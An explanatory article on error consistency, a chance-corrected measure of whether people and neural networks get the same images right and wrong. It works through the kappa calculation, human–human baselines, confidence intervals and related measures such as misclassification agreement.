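# Error consistency: do people and neural networks make mistakes on the same inputs?

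## What it means for a person and a machine to make the same mistake

Error consistency measures how far two observers get the same items right and the same items wrong, beyond the agreement expected by chance. An observer is any person or machine that answers the test, such as a volunteer or a neural network, and an item is one input, such as a photograph or a question. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced the measure in *Beyond accuracy* to compare human and machine vision, and researchers have since adapted it to language models.

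Suppose a person and a network label the same ten photographs. The person misses photographs 3 and 7, and the network misses 5 and 9. Both are 80% accurate, but they have no mistakes in common. If the network had missed 3 and 7 instead, its accuracy would still be 80%, because accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes. But it would have gotten exactly the same photographs right and wrong as the person.

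Some overlap will happen by chance. If two unrelated observers each misclassify two of the same ten photographs, they will have no mistakes in common about 62% of the time, one in common 36% of the time and both in common 2% of the time. Ten photographs are therefore too few to distinguish a meaningful overlap from an accidental one, and real comparisons use hundreds of items. They also need a score that subtracts the overlap expected by chance, and the statistic used for this is Cohen's kappa.

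The inputs that an observer gets wrong are evidence of how it arrives at its answers. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hooves and convinced many experts in 1904 that he could think. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The particular questions Hans got wrong showed that he was reading faces rather than doing arithmetic, which a count of his right answers could not have shown.

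Geirhos and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks. Two systems can be equally accurate while working in very different ways, but if they work in the same way, they should fail on the same inputs. Shared errors are therefore a necessary sign of a shared strategy but not a sufficient one, because different procedures can produce identical outputs. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, put a list in order through different steps but always end with the same list.

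When errors are partly luck, two observers can have an error consistency of zero and still use the same strategy, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they also take zero to imply different strategies. Two people who see in exactly the same way might each have an even chance of recognising each photograph in a blurred set. They would disagree on about half of the photographs, just as two unrelated observers would. Errors are evidence of strategy only to the extent that they depend on the item. The usual remedy is to measure how well pairs of people agree on the same items and judge the machine against this human–human level.

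### The models and the photographs

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that take in the pixels of a picture and output a score for every label on a list. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A neural network learns to classify images from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers run many labelled photographs through the network and adjust its internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs mostly match the labels.

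Researchers have trained and tested many of these networks on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard classification task has 1,000 classes, some as specific as a single breed of dog. Few volunteers could keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed offered people 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair, and the researchers grouped the networks' finer labels into the same categories. In all such work, an answer is "wrong" if it differs from the label in the collection.

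Three names for kinds of model recur in the literature:

- A convolutional network passes small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, wherever the pattern occurs. Later layers combine these responses, so that information from distant parts of the picture comes together only gradually.
- A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes, at every layer, how much each patch should influence every other. Opposite corners of the picture can affect each other from the start.
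- A vision-language model learns from pictures together with text. Some versions score how well a picture fits a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", which lets a user supply any list of labels. Others generate a written answer to a question about the picture.

These categories overlap, since many vision-language models contain a vision transformer. "Convolutional" and "transformer" describe how a network processes a picture, while "vision-language" describes what a model learns from. If a vision-language model's mistakes are more like people's than a convolutional network's are, the cause could be the design or the training material, and the comparison alone can't show which.

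### Three kinds of sameness

In ordinary speech, "the same mistake" can mean at least three things, and a person and a machine may make the same mistake in one sense but not in the others.

Error consistency captures only whether a person and a machine miss the same items. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that the calculation reduces every response to right or wrong before comparing them. If a person labels a photograph of a cat "dog" and a network labels it "bicycle", the two count as agreeing on that photograph because both are wrong, although few people would call those the same mistake.

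A person and a machine may give the same wrong answer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measure this separately with misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same category on items that both get wrong. With 16 categories, there are 15 possible wrong answers for any picture, so choosing the same one suggests more strongly than a shared error alone that the same feature misled both observers. This evidence would be stronger if all 15 were equally likely, but someone who fails to recognise a cat is more likely to answer "dog" than "bicycle". Misclassification agreement also requires many items, because it uses only those that both observers get wrong. If two observers are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 4% of items, or about six pictures in a set of 160.

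A related measure is how often a model gives the answer that people usually give, right or wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) applies this to silhouettes, taking the most common response of ten observers to each image as the human answer. If most people mistake the outline of a wolf for a dog, a model that outputs "wolf" is more accurate but agrees less with people.

Finally, the same items may be hard for both. An item's difficulty for a group is the share of the group who get it wrong. One person may miss a photograph because it is hard or because they blinked, but if nine out of ten people miss it, the photograph is almost certainly hard. *More Accurate, Less Human* therefore also compares the model's result on each image with the fraction of ten observers who got that image right. Using a group removes much of the luck that affected the two people with the blurred photographs.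 It also hides how much the people in the group differed from one another, so the pairwise human–human level is still needed as a ceiling. Difficulty is harder to measure for a machine, since a typical classifier gives the same answer each time it processes the same picture. To get a graded measure, researchers have to use a group of models or the scores behind the answer.

Psychologists wanted to explain individual responses before any of these networks existed. In 1964 David Green published a paper on the consistency of listeners' judgments in detecting sounds. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Green argued that psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli such as tones and flashes relate to what people perceive, should aim to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. He called this approach "molecular", in contrast to "molar" analysis, which works with totals and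 averages. Green also expected that accuracy would stop being a good way to judge models of perception once the models became good enough.

A confusion matrix, which is a table of how often an observer gives each answer to each category of picture, illustrates the difference. Suppose a person and a network each see the same twenty cats and label eighteen "cat" and two "dog". Their confusion matrices for cats are identical. But the person may have mislabeled two cats in dim light, and the network two cats on a patterned sofa. The table is molar, so it cannot show that they got different cats wrong.

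### Four readings of "alien"

Many writers describe machine intelligence as alien, but they do not all mean the same thing. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) uses the word for minds that arise from a different process than ours and may generalise differently. He does not discuss which items they get wrong. Mitchell notes that "alien intelligences" is a widely used description of language models, and uses it to argue that researchers should test them with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals, which are alien in their own way. In the abstract of her 2025 keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she also claims that AI systems beat people on many benchmarks but still struggle "in unhumanlike ways" on real tasks that call for the same abilities.

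*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that AI mistakes stand out for their weirdness, rather than their number or severity. In the authors' account, human errors cluster at the edges of what a person knows, and a person who is bad at calculus will often admit it. Language models' errors are scattered across topics and made with full confidence, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Schneier and Sanders support this with examples, not counts, and they were writing about the models of early 2025.

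To test any of this, "alien" has to become something that an experiment could show to be false. There are at least four candidates:

1. People and machines share errors no more often than chance would produce.
2. People and machines share errors less often than pairs of people do.
3. People cannot foresee a machine's errors, or make sense of them afterwards.
4. Machines share errors with one another that people do not make.

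These call for different data, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others. One person and one machine answering the same items are enough to begin checking for overlap beyond chance. A comparison with the human–human level needs several people. It also makes it easier to call a machine "alien", because the machine's overlap with people could be far above chance and still fall short of the overlap between two people. The human–human level also limits how much agreement we should expect from a machine. Xu and colleagues point out that where people show no agreement with each other, we shouldn't expect a model to agree with them.

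Overlap scores do not measure whether people can foresee a machine's errors. A network that failed on every upside-down photograph would share few errors with people, yet anyone could learn to predict its failures in a few minutes. To test foresight, an experimenter has to show people the items and ask them where the machine will go wrong. This kind of predictability is closest to what Schneier and Sanders have in mind. Machines may also share errors with one another. A second network could catch many of the first one's mistakes if the two depart from people in different ways, but not if they depart in the same way.

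Much of the scepticism about alien errors concerns whether the tests are fair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on cognitive science's distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. Mitchell describes a standard example from developmental psychology. Jean Piaget saw that young infants do not search for a toy under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Later researchers replied that the infants may know this but be unable to remember the toy for long enough, or to coordinate the reach. Researchers can misjudge machines in the same way, because human participants often get instructions and practice trials when a model gets neither. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call the resulting mistake "anthropocentric bias", which means dismissing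 a capacity because it does not look human, or holding models to standards that people would not meet either. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarises a similar argument made by Chaz Firestone in 2020, that a gap between people and machines may come from how researchers give each of them the task.

This objection applies to object recognition. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and networks have no equivalent of such a brief exposure. Some human errors will be due to it, and no network could be expected to reproduce them. This weakens the inference from "the errors differ" to "the machine sees in a different way", but the errors still differ. That difference matters to anyone who relies on a machine, because they depend on its performance, whatever its competence.

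Schneier and Sanders concede that people share some of the weirdness. Small changes in the wording of a question can swing a language model's answer, and pollsters know that wording does the same to people. *Shared Minds* (2026) goes much further, arguing that human and artificial cognition are "very much alike" because people also think largely by statistical shortcuts. Even if that is right, the shortcuts people use and those machines use may fail on different items.

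The question matters in practice because societies have spent a long time learning how people fail. Schneier and Sanders point out that casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades with repetition, and that hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Each precaution depends on predicting where people will make mistakes. Klein and colleagues name law and medicine as fields where it is crucial to know whether networks judge information as people do. A doctor might review a machine's readings of medical scans, for example, but have time to recheck only some of them. She will choose the blurred and cluttered scans, because she knows from experience that her colleagues get those wrong. If the machine's errors are on clear scans instead, she will spend her time on readings that were already correct.

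## Computing the error-consistency score

To compute error consistency, a researcher needs two observers' responses to the same items and the correct answer to each. The observers can see the items in different orders, as long as the researcher can match their responses item by item. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a new random order for each person because people tire. If everyone saw the same images last, fatigue would tend to cause shared mistakes on those images.

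The calculation has four steps:

1. Mark every response right or wrong.
2. Count the items on which the two observers match, either because both are right or because both are wrong. Divide by the number of items to get the observed agreement.
3. Work out chance agreement from the two accuracies, p1 and p2. Unrelated observers would both be right on a share p1p2 of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so chance agreement is p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).
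4. Compute κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most it could be if the observers matched on every item. The name "error consistency" is slightly imprecise, because step 2 also counts the items that both observers got right. Geirhos and colleagues chose it because errors are the most informative responses when both observers are usually right.

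### From answers to correctness

Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960 to measure agreement between raters, such as two clinicians who sort the same patients into diagnoses. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes it as the best known of several measures that correct for chance. Raters often have no answer key, so Cohen's version compares their answers directly. Geirhos and colleagues kept the formula but applied it to whether each answer was correct.

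This makes a large difference when both observers are accurate. Suppose two observers are each 95% accurate on pictures from 16 equally common categories and have no mistakes in common. They give the same answer to 90% of the pictures, while chance agreement between their answers is only about 6%, so Cohen's original version of κ is about 0.89. It is high only because both observers usually choose the right label. When κ is computed on correctness instead, chance agreement is 90.5% and κ is −0.05, which correctly gives no sign of shared mistakes. Chance agreement then depends only on the two accuracies and not on the number of categories, as Klein and colleagues point out.

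### An example with 160 images

In one experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people identified 160 silhouettes with an average accuracy of about 0.75. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 0.54. The counts in this table are hypothetical, but they match those accuracies.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Person wrong | 14 | 26 | 40 |
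| Total | 86 | 74 | 160 |

The person's accuracy is 120/160 = 0.75 and the model's is 86/160 = 0.5375. Both are right on 72 images and both are wrong on 26, so observed agreement is 98/160 = 0.6125. Chance agreement is (0.75 × 0.5375) + (0.25 × 0.4625), or about 0.519. This gives κ = (0.6125 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519), which is about 0.19.

The same calculation is easier to follow using counts of images. Two unrelated observers with these accuracies would match on 83 of the 160 images on average. This pair matched on 98, which is 15 more than expected. Matching on all 160 would have been 77 more than expected, and 15/77 is again 0.19.

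Chance accounts for 52 of the 61 percentage points of raw agreement between the person and the model, so they agree less closely than the raw figure makes it seem. Raw agreement also rises with accuracy, whether or not the observers share any mistakes. Two observers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never fail on the same one.

This affects how real models rank. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with people on the model-vs-human benchmark, a public set of altered images and people's responses to them in the laboratory. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, had the highest raw agreement with people, at 0.764. CLIP, a vision-language model, was just behind at 0.758. CLIP had the highest error consistency, at 0.281,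 while Noisy Student ranked 45th, at 0.169. Noisy Student was also the most accurate of the 52 models, which raised its raw agreement without making its mistakes more like people's.

### What the values mean

A κ of 1 means that the observers got exactly the same items right and the same items wrong. This is possible only if they are equally accurate, so the pair in the example could not have reached it. A κ of 0 means that they matched as often as chance would predict. If κ is negative, one observer tends to succeed where the other fails. If the model in the example had correctly identified all 40 silhouettes that the person missed, with its overall accuracy unchanged, the two would have matched on only 46 images and κ would have been −0.48. Values slightly above or below zero may be due to chance, especially with few items.

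Klein and colleagues interpret values between 0 and 1 by imagining two equally accurate observers. The second copies the first on a fraction c of the items and responds independently on the rest. They agree on every copied item and at the chance rate on the others, so observed agreement is c + (1 − c) × chance agreement. Substituting this into the formula gives κ = c. A score of 0.3 is therefore what copying 30% of the responses would produce, though networks aren't assumed to copy people. This interpretation also holds when the accuracies differ, provided that the observer being copied is right on exactly half of the items.

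Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, write the same formula in terms of r, the share of items that both observers get right: κ = 2(r − p1p2) / (p1 + p2 − 2p1p2). In the example, r is 72/160 = 0.45 and p1p2 is about 0.403, which again gives 0.19. The term r − p1p2 is the covariance between the two observers' results, which measures how much they tend to succeed on the same items. *More Accurate, Less Human* accordingly describes error consistency as a measure of whether a model finds hard what people find hard.

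Researchers in other fields often label ranges of κ. On a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, 0.19 is "slight" agreement and 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair". They based the cut-offs on personal opinion, and the labels are of little use here because even people may agree only slightly with each other about a difficult set of images.

### The human–human level

The human–human level is a better reference point. It is the average κ across every pair of people who answered the same items, which means 45 pairs for ten people. On 80 of the silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human* reports an average of 0.489, with individual pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. The model in the example would therefore reach about 40% of the human–human level, and it would still agree with its person better than some people agreed with each other. Because agreement varies so much between pairs, a single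 volunteer does not represent people in general well.

Comparing a model's κ with the theoretical maximum of 1 can make the model look less human than it is. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on another set of out-of-distribution images, reports κ scores between 0.15 and 0.45, out of a possible 1, and takes this as a sign that people and machines still behave quite differently. That may be true, but a score far below 1 is weak evidence for it, since pairs of people often score far below 1 as well.

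There are two common ways to score a model against a group of people. Geirhos and colleagues compute κ with each person and average the results. *More Accurate, Less Human* computes it once, using the share of people who got each image right. The two methods differed by at most 0.013 across its 45 models. To test whether the second method favours models, since a group average is less erratic than any one person, the same study used it to score each of its ten people against the other nine. The average was 0.487, almost the same as the 0.489 from comparing people in pairs.

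A model can score above the human–human level without being "more human" than people. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one person misses numbers 1 to 20, another misses 21 to 40, and a model misses 11 to 30. The two people have a κ of −0.25 with each other, but the model has a κ of 0.375 with each of them because it shares half of each person's mistakes. Wolff and colleagues make the same point by imagining one person who is always right and another who is always wrong. A model that is right half the time would agree with each of them more often than they agree with each other. Their example works for raw agreement but not for error consistency, because κ is zero for all three pairs.

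### Averaging over people, distortions and image sets

A single published score often summarises hundreds of these comparisons. The model-vs-human benchmark contains 17 sets of images. Twelve contain images with a distortion, such as noise or reduced contrast, usually at several strengths. The other five, which include sketches and silhouettes, have only one version each. Wolff and colleagues count 46 conditions in total, where a condition is one image set at one strength.

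Within each condition, the benchmark averages the model's κ with each person. It then averages over the strengths in each image set, and finally over the 17 sets. It computes the human–human level the same way, comparing each person in turn with everyone else. The benchmark leaves out the easiest version of each distortion, because it hardly tests unfamiliar images. It also leaves out any condition in which people's average accuracy is below 0.2, because their errors would be mostly guesses.

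It is important to compute κ within each condition before averaging, because pooling conditions that differ in difficulty can inflate it. Suppose two observers whose errors are independent are each 95% accurate on 100 clear images and 25% accurate on 100 very noisy ones. Within each group, their expected κ is zero. If a researcher pooled all 200 images, both observers would have an accuracy of 0.60, so chance agreement would be 0.52. Their actual agreement would be about 0.765, giving a κ of 0.51. The pooled κ is high because both observers find noisy images harder, even though they do not tend to fail on the same noisy images.

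Equal weighting is more debatable. Each person saw 160 silhouettes but 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Each set counts for one seventeenth of the final score, so a silhouette has roughly eight times the influence of a cue-conflict image. This stops the largest sets from dominating, but the final score also depends on which distortions the benchmark includes, so it is useful to read a model's scores on the separate sets too.

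### Which wrong answer

In the example, the person and the model both failed on 26 silhouettes. κ would be 0.19 whether they gave the same wrong answer to all 26 or to none. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced misclassification agreement to capture this difference. It gives the analogy of two students who keep choosing the same wrong options and so may share a misunderstanding.

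Misclassification agreement applies Cohen's original formula to the observers' answers, but only on items that both got wrong. Suppose the person and the model chose the same wrong category for 10 of the 26 silhouettes, a share of 0.38. Chance agreement depends on how often each gives each wrong answer. For example, if both often answer "dog" when they are wrong, their answers will often match by chance. If chance agreement were 0.12, misclassification agreement would be (0.38 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 0.30.

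Models can rank differently on the two kinds of agreement. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran vision-language models three times on a path-following test in which each answer is a sequence of eight colours, and compared each model's runs with one another. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than Gemini 3 Flash about which images it failed on, with a κ of 0.78 against 0.65. But when two runs failed on the same image, GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. These percentages are not corrected for chance, but accidental matches should be rare because there are so many possible sequences.

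### Necessary but not sufficient

Two systems that use the same strategy should make similar errors, but similar errors do not prove that they use the same strategy. For example, Quicksort and Mergesort are different algorithms, but they always return the same sorted list, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues contrast them with a third procedure, Permute, which shuffles the list. Because a shuffled list is usually not sorted, a few trials would be enough to show that Permute works differently.

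Error consistency gives even less information than a full comparison of outputs, because it covers only the items in the test and only whether each answer was right. A program that returned every list unchanged would match Quicksort perfectly on lists already in order. Agreement can also come from the items themselves. If some photographs are so dark that almost nothing is visible, any system will tend to fail on them, so κ can be well above zero even between two very different systems.

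Geirhos and colleagues do not always keep to their own caveat. Elsewhere in the same paper, they equate a κ above zero with "similar strategies" and infer from high scores between networks that the networks work in fairly similar ways. The scores are compatible with that conclusion but do not establish it. *More Accurate, Less Human* is more cautious, stating that agreement in behaviour does not imply human-like internal mechanisms. A low score can be stronger evidence against a shared strategy than a high score is for one, provided that people agree with one another on the same items and that a difference in accuracy has not forced the score down.

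## Checking whether the score can be trusted

In the example with 160 silhouettes, the person identified 120 and the model 86. Even if the person had identified all 86 that the model did, the model would still have failed on 34 images that the person got right. The two could therefore have matched on at most 126 images, which limits κ to about 0.56. The actual score of 0.19 is about a third of that maximum.

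The score also comes from only 160 images, and another 160 would have given a different score. A researcher can estimate the effect of both problems before drawing conclusions from κ. For some questions, a different measure works better.

### How a difference in accuracy limits κ

Two observers can match on at most a share 1 − |p1 − p2| of the items, because the more accurate one must be right on some items that the other gets wrong. The highest possible κ is therefore:

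κ max = (1 − |p1 − p2| − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the silhouettes this is (0.7875 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519), or 0.56.

The limit depends on where the two accuracies lie as well as on the gap between them. Accuracies of 40% and 60% allow a κ of up to 0.62, but accuracies of 75% and 95% allow only 0.27. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) derives a limit from the gap alone. If the accuracies differ by d, κ is at most (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). This assumes the most favourable case, with one accuracy as far above 50% as the other is below it, so it gives a slightly looser limit of 0.59 for the silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues state their limits in terms of chance agreement, which doesn't help here because their upper limit is 1 whenever chance agreement is at least one half, since two equally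 accurate observers could have produced the same chance agreement.

If exactly one observer is perfect, κ is always 0. Suppose the person had identified all 160 silhouettes. The person and the model would then agree on the 86 images the model got right. Chance agreement is also 86 out of 160, since (1 × 0.5375) + (0 × 0.4625) = 0.5375. The two values are equal whatever the model's accuracy, so κ is 0. Klein and colleagues prove this in general and show that the same holds if one observer is always wrong. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined. A κ of 0 alongside a perfect score is therefore not evidence that the observers work differently, because one of them made no errors to compare.

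An almost perfect observer causes nearly the same problem. If the person had missed one silhouette, κ would be 0.015 if the model also missed it and −0.012 if the model got it right. One accidental response by the person could therefore decide whether the score is positive or negative.

Unequal accuracy also complicates the human–human level. Klein and colleagues point out that we should expect higher scores between people on the model-vs-human benchmark, because pairs of people differ less in accuracy than people and models do. Leaving out the conditions with large accuracy gaps would not solve this, because each model would then be tested on different images and the benchmark could no longer compare models fairly. In 2020, Veli Safak proposed rescaling κ between its lowest and highest possible values. Dividing the example's 0.19 by its limit of 0.56 gives 0.35. But the rescaled score becomes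 unstable when the limit is small, and the method fails when one observer is perfect, because the limit is then zero.

### κ as a share of copied answers

The copying model of Klein and colleagues, in which κ equals the share c of copied results when the accuracies are equal, also covers unequal accuracies. κ is then c multiplied by a mismatch factor f:

f = 2p1(1 − p1) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p1 is the copied observer's accuracy. For the silhouettes, f = 0.375 / 0.481 ≈ 0.78 and c = 0.195 / 0.78 = 0.25. A model that copied the person on a quarter of the images and was right on 47% of the others would have the same accuracy and κ.

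The copied share, c, always equals the model's accuracy on images the person got right minus its accuracy on images the person missed, even if the model copied nothing. Here the model was right on 72 of the 120 images that the person got right, or 60%, and on 14 of the 40 that the person missed, or 35%, so c is 25 percentage points.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) uses a closely related score, "matching percentage on a balanced set". Applied to right and wrong results, it averages the model's success rate where the person succeeded (60%) and its failure rate where the person failed (65%). The result, 62.5%, is the copied share rescaled so that chance is 50%. By this measure, machine classifiers resembled one another more than they resembled people, even when built on different networks.

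Unlike κ, the copied share c depends on which observer is the reference. If the person copied the model, c would be 0.19 instead of 0.25. It makes sense to use the person as the reference in all comparisons with people.

The mismatch factor, f, matters most when a researcher compares models of very different accuracy. If people are right on 75% of the images, f is 0.75 for a model that is right on half of them and 1.25 for one that is right on 90%. Two models with the same copied share could have quite different κ values. If people are right on exactly half of the images, f is 1 for every model, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time.

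This makes κ easier to interpret but does not remove the limit on κ. Suppose a person is right on 50 of 100 images and a model on 90. Even if the person also gets the model's ten errors wrong, both are right or both are wrong on only 60 images, and κ is 0.2. A different formula would not help, because a much more accurate model makes too few errors to share most of the person's.

### How much of the score is luck

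To find out how far κ might vary from one set of images to another, Klein and colleagues use bootstrapping, which treats the existing images as a stand-in for all the images the researcher could have used:

1. Draw 160 images at random from the 160 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep the person's and the model's results for each image together, and compute κ on the new set.
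3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The rest span the 95% confidence interval.

For the silhouettes, the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.33. Pairs of people averaged 0.49, so the model could be anywhere from 12% to 68% of the human–human level. The two ends of that range would lead to very different conclusions about how human its errors are, and we can't tell from this one pair which is right. The interval accounts only for the choice of images, not the choice of volunteer, which could change the score a lot because agreement varies widely between pairs of people.

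When Cohen introduced κ, he gave a formula for the confidence interval for κ, but later statisticians showed that it was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues warn that many publications, including influential ones, still use it.

A significance test checks only whether two unrelated observers could plausibly have scored this high. Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of observers whose results are independent, varying their accuracies around the measured values because those are estimates too. The p-value is the share of simulated pairs whose κ is at least as far from zero as the real one. With the accuracies in the example, unrelated observers would score between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of experiments. A κ of 0.19 or more in either direction would occur in fewer than 1% of them, so this model and this person almost certainly share errors beyond chance. But the test does not show whether they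 share many, or whether another model shares more.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many images. With 1,000 silhouettes instead of 160, the example's interval would narrow to roughly 0.14 to 0.25. Klein and colleagues simulated two equally accurate observers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that with 400 trials, intervals still spanned about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines on the benchmark.

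Very high or very low accuracy widens the intervals and makes the estimates too low on average. When the data contain few errors, some resamples will include none from one of the observers, and each of those resamples contributes a κ of zero.

### What happens to published rankings

Klein and colleagues applied bootstrapping to the 52 models on the model-vs-human benchmark, repeating the whole calculation from individual conditions to the final average. The results still supported the main finding that people agree with one another more than any model agrees with people. The ranking of the models was less certain. CLIP came first, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours.

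Klein and colleagues also compared the original ranking with the rankings from 10,000 resamples and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.88. This statistic is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so 0.88 means that 94% of pairs kept their order. They give the figure as 88%, which understates the ranking's stability. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 pairs would swap in a typical resample. The benchmark can therefore distinguish models near the top from models near the bottom, but a difference of a few places means little.

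Two models' κs can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, however, because all 52 models saw the same images and an unusually hard set would tend to affect them together. A researcher comparing two models should therefore compute the difference between their κs in every resample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the primate brain, has the same problem. Most of its tests use recordings from neurons, but one part uses the images and human answers from the model-vs-human benchmark. That part divides each κ by the human–human level for the same condition.

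Brain-Score does not store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues could not resample them and used the copying model to simulate answers that would give the published scores. They did not know the models' accuracies either, but a given κ is possible only within a certain range of accuracies, so they used the middle of that range. Among the 30 models with the highest scores, a network trained with CLIP's method was again first, but any of the top ten could have been second. The intervals from these simulations rest on more assumptions than the ones for the 52 models, but they show the same problem.

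A ranking can also be unreliable because it measures something other than shared errors. CORnet-S is a network whose recurrent connections let it process the same picture repeatedly. Its designers used its high Brain-Score to argue that it was the best available model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Geirhos and colleagues tested it on 1,280 cue-conflict images. Its κ with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.331 between people. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other. The difference between 0.066 and 0.068 is far too small to mean anything, but with so many images, sampling error cannot explain the gap between either score and 0.331.

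### How many images, and how hard

Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer, with an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%. They explain that psychophysics researchers usually aim for a similar accuracy because it keeps volunteers motivated and leaves enough errors to study.

The advice to aim for 75% accuracy seems to conflict with their other recommendation, that people should be right on half of the images, and they do not reconcile the two. The 50% target makes κ equal to the copied share whatever the model's accuracy, while the 75% target guards against scores that are too close to perfect or to guessing. Which matters more depends partly on the number of possible answers. With two choices, guessing is right half the time, so 50% accuracy would mean that the errors were due to luck. With 16 categories, guessing is right only about 6% of the time, so people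 who are right on half of the images are still recognising a great deal.

For most experiments, 75% is the more practical target. The mismatch factor is easy to calculate from the two accuracies, so a researcher who misses 50% can report the copied share next to κ and lose little. A test that bored the volunteers or left them guessing is much harder to recover from. Aiming lower makes the most sense for a 16-category test meant to compare models of very different accuracy.

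### Keeping the wrong answers

Misclassification agreement, which compares the wrong answers two observers give, often differs from κ. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* compared the two measures across 14 of the benchmark's image sets and found that many pairs of observers scored high on one and low on the other. High κ with low misclassification agreement occurred mostly on badly degraded images, where both observers did poorly. The opposite pattern occurred mostly where both were accurate.

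Xu and colleagues found similar differences in people. Mild noise and mild blur produced about the same κ between volunteers, but the volunteers chose the same wrong category much more often for the noisy images. At very low contrast, they agreed unusually well about which images they could recognise, but rather poorly about what to call the rest. One explanation is that some distortions make an object look like something else while others hide it, a difference that κ cannot detect.

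Misclassification agreement can also reveal differences between networks that κ misses. On a set of difficult natural photographs, it showed that Inception, a convolutional network, differed from other convolutional networks. A comparison of the networks' internal activity showed the same difference, but κ detected it less well. However, misclassification agreement needs many shared errors, and it mostly compares guesses when images are nearly unrecognisable.

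Class-level error divergence compares the kinds of mistakes two observers make, ignoring which images they made them on. The researcher first builds a confusion matrix for each observer that contains only errors. For each true category, the researcher adds a small constant to the counts of wrong answers, so that rare answers do not count as impossible, and converts the counts to proportions. The researcher then compares the two observers' proportions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. The final score is the sum of these divergences, with more weight given to categories with more errors.

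Because the measure discards individual images, the two observers need not have seen the same ones. A researcher can use an old study that published only its confusion matrices, or compare people's errors under one distortion with their errors under another. Xu and colleagues made such a comparison between distortions and found that people's errors depended more on how difficult the images were than on the type of distortion. However, *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* defines the measure with each category weighted by its raw number of errors. The total therefore grows with the number of errors, and scores from tests of different sizes are not directly comparable.

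An earlier paper, *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), calculated two distances between observers, and their relation to κ depended on which part of the confusion matrix they used. The first compared how the observers' errors were spread over the 16 true categories and was strongly related to κ. The second compared errors across all 240 combinations of a true category and a wrong answer and showed no relation to κ. The two distances can differ because two observers can have trouble with the same categories but give different wrong answers.

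### Comparing how hard each image is

Difficulty correlation instead measures whether the images that are hardest for people are also hardest for the model. Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) used it in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*. They placed computer-rendered objects of 24 kinds on random backgrounds and showed each image for a tenth of a second, after which the viewer chose between two objects. They collected about 930,000 responses from 1,472 people online and 836,000 from five macaque monkeys.

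Their most detailed analysis used 240 images, with about 1,400 human responses to each. For every image, they calculated how well people could tell its object from the others, correcting for any tendency to choose that object too often. They then subtracted the average for all images of the same object. Without this step, a model could score well just because it recognized zebras more accurately than bears, as people do. About half of the variation in difficulty remained after the subtraction, and this half came from differences between images of the same object.

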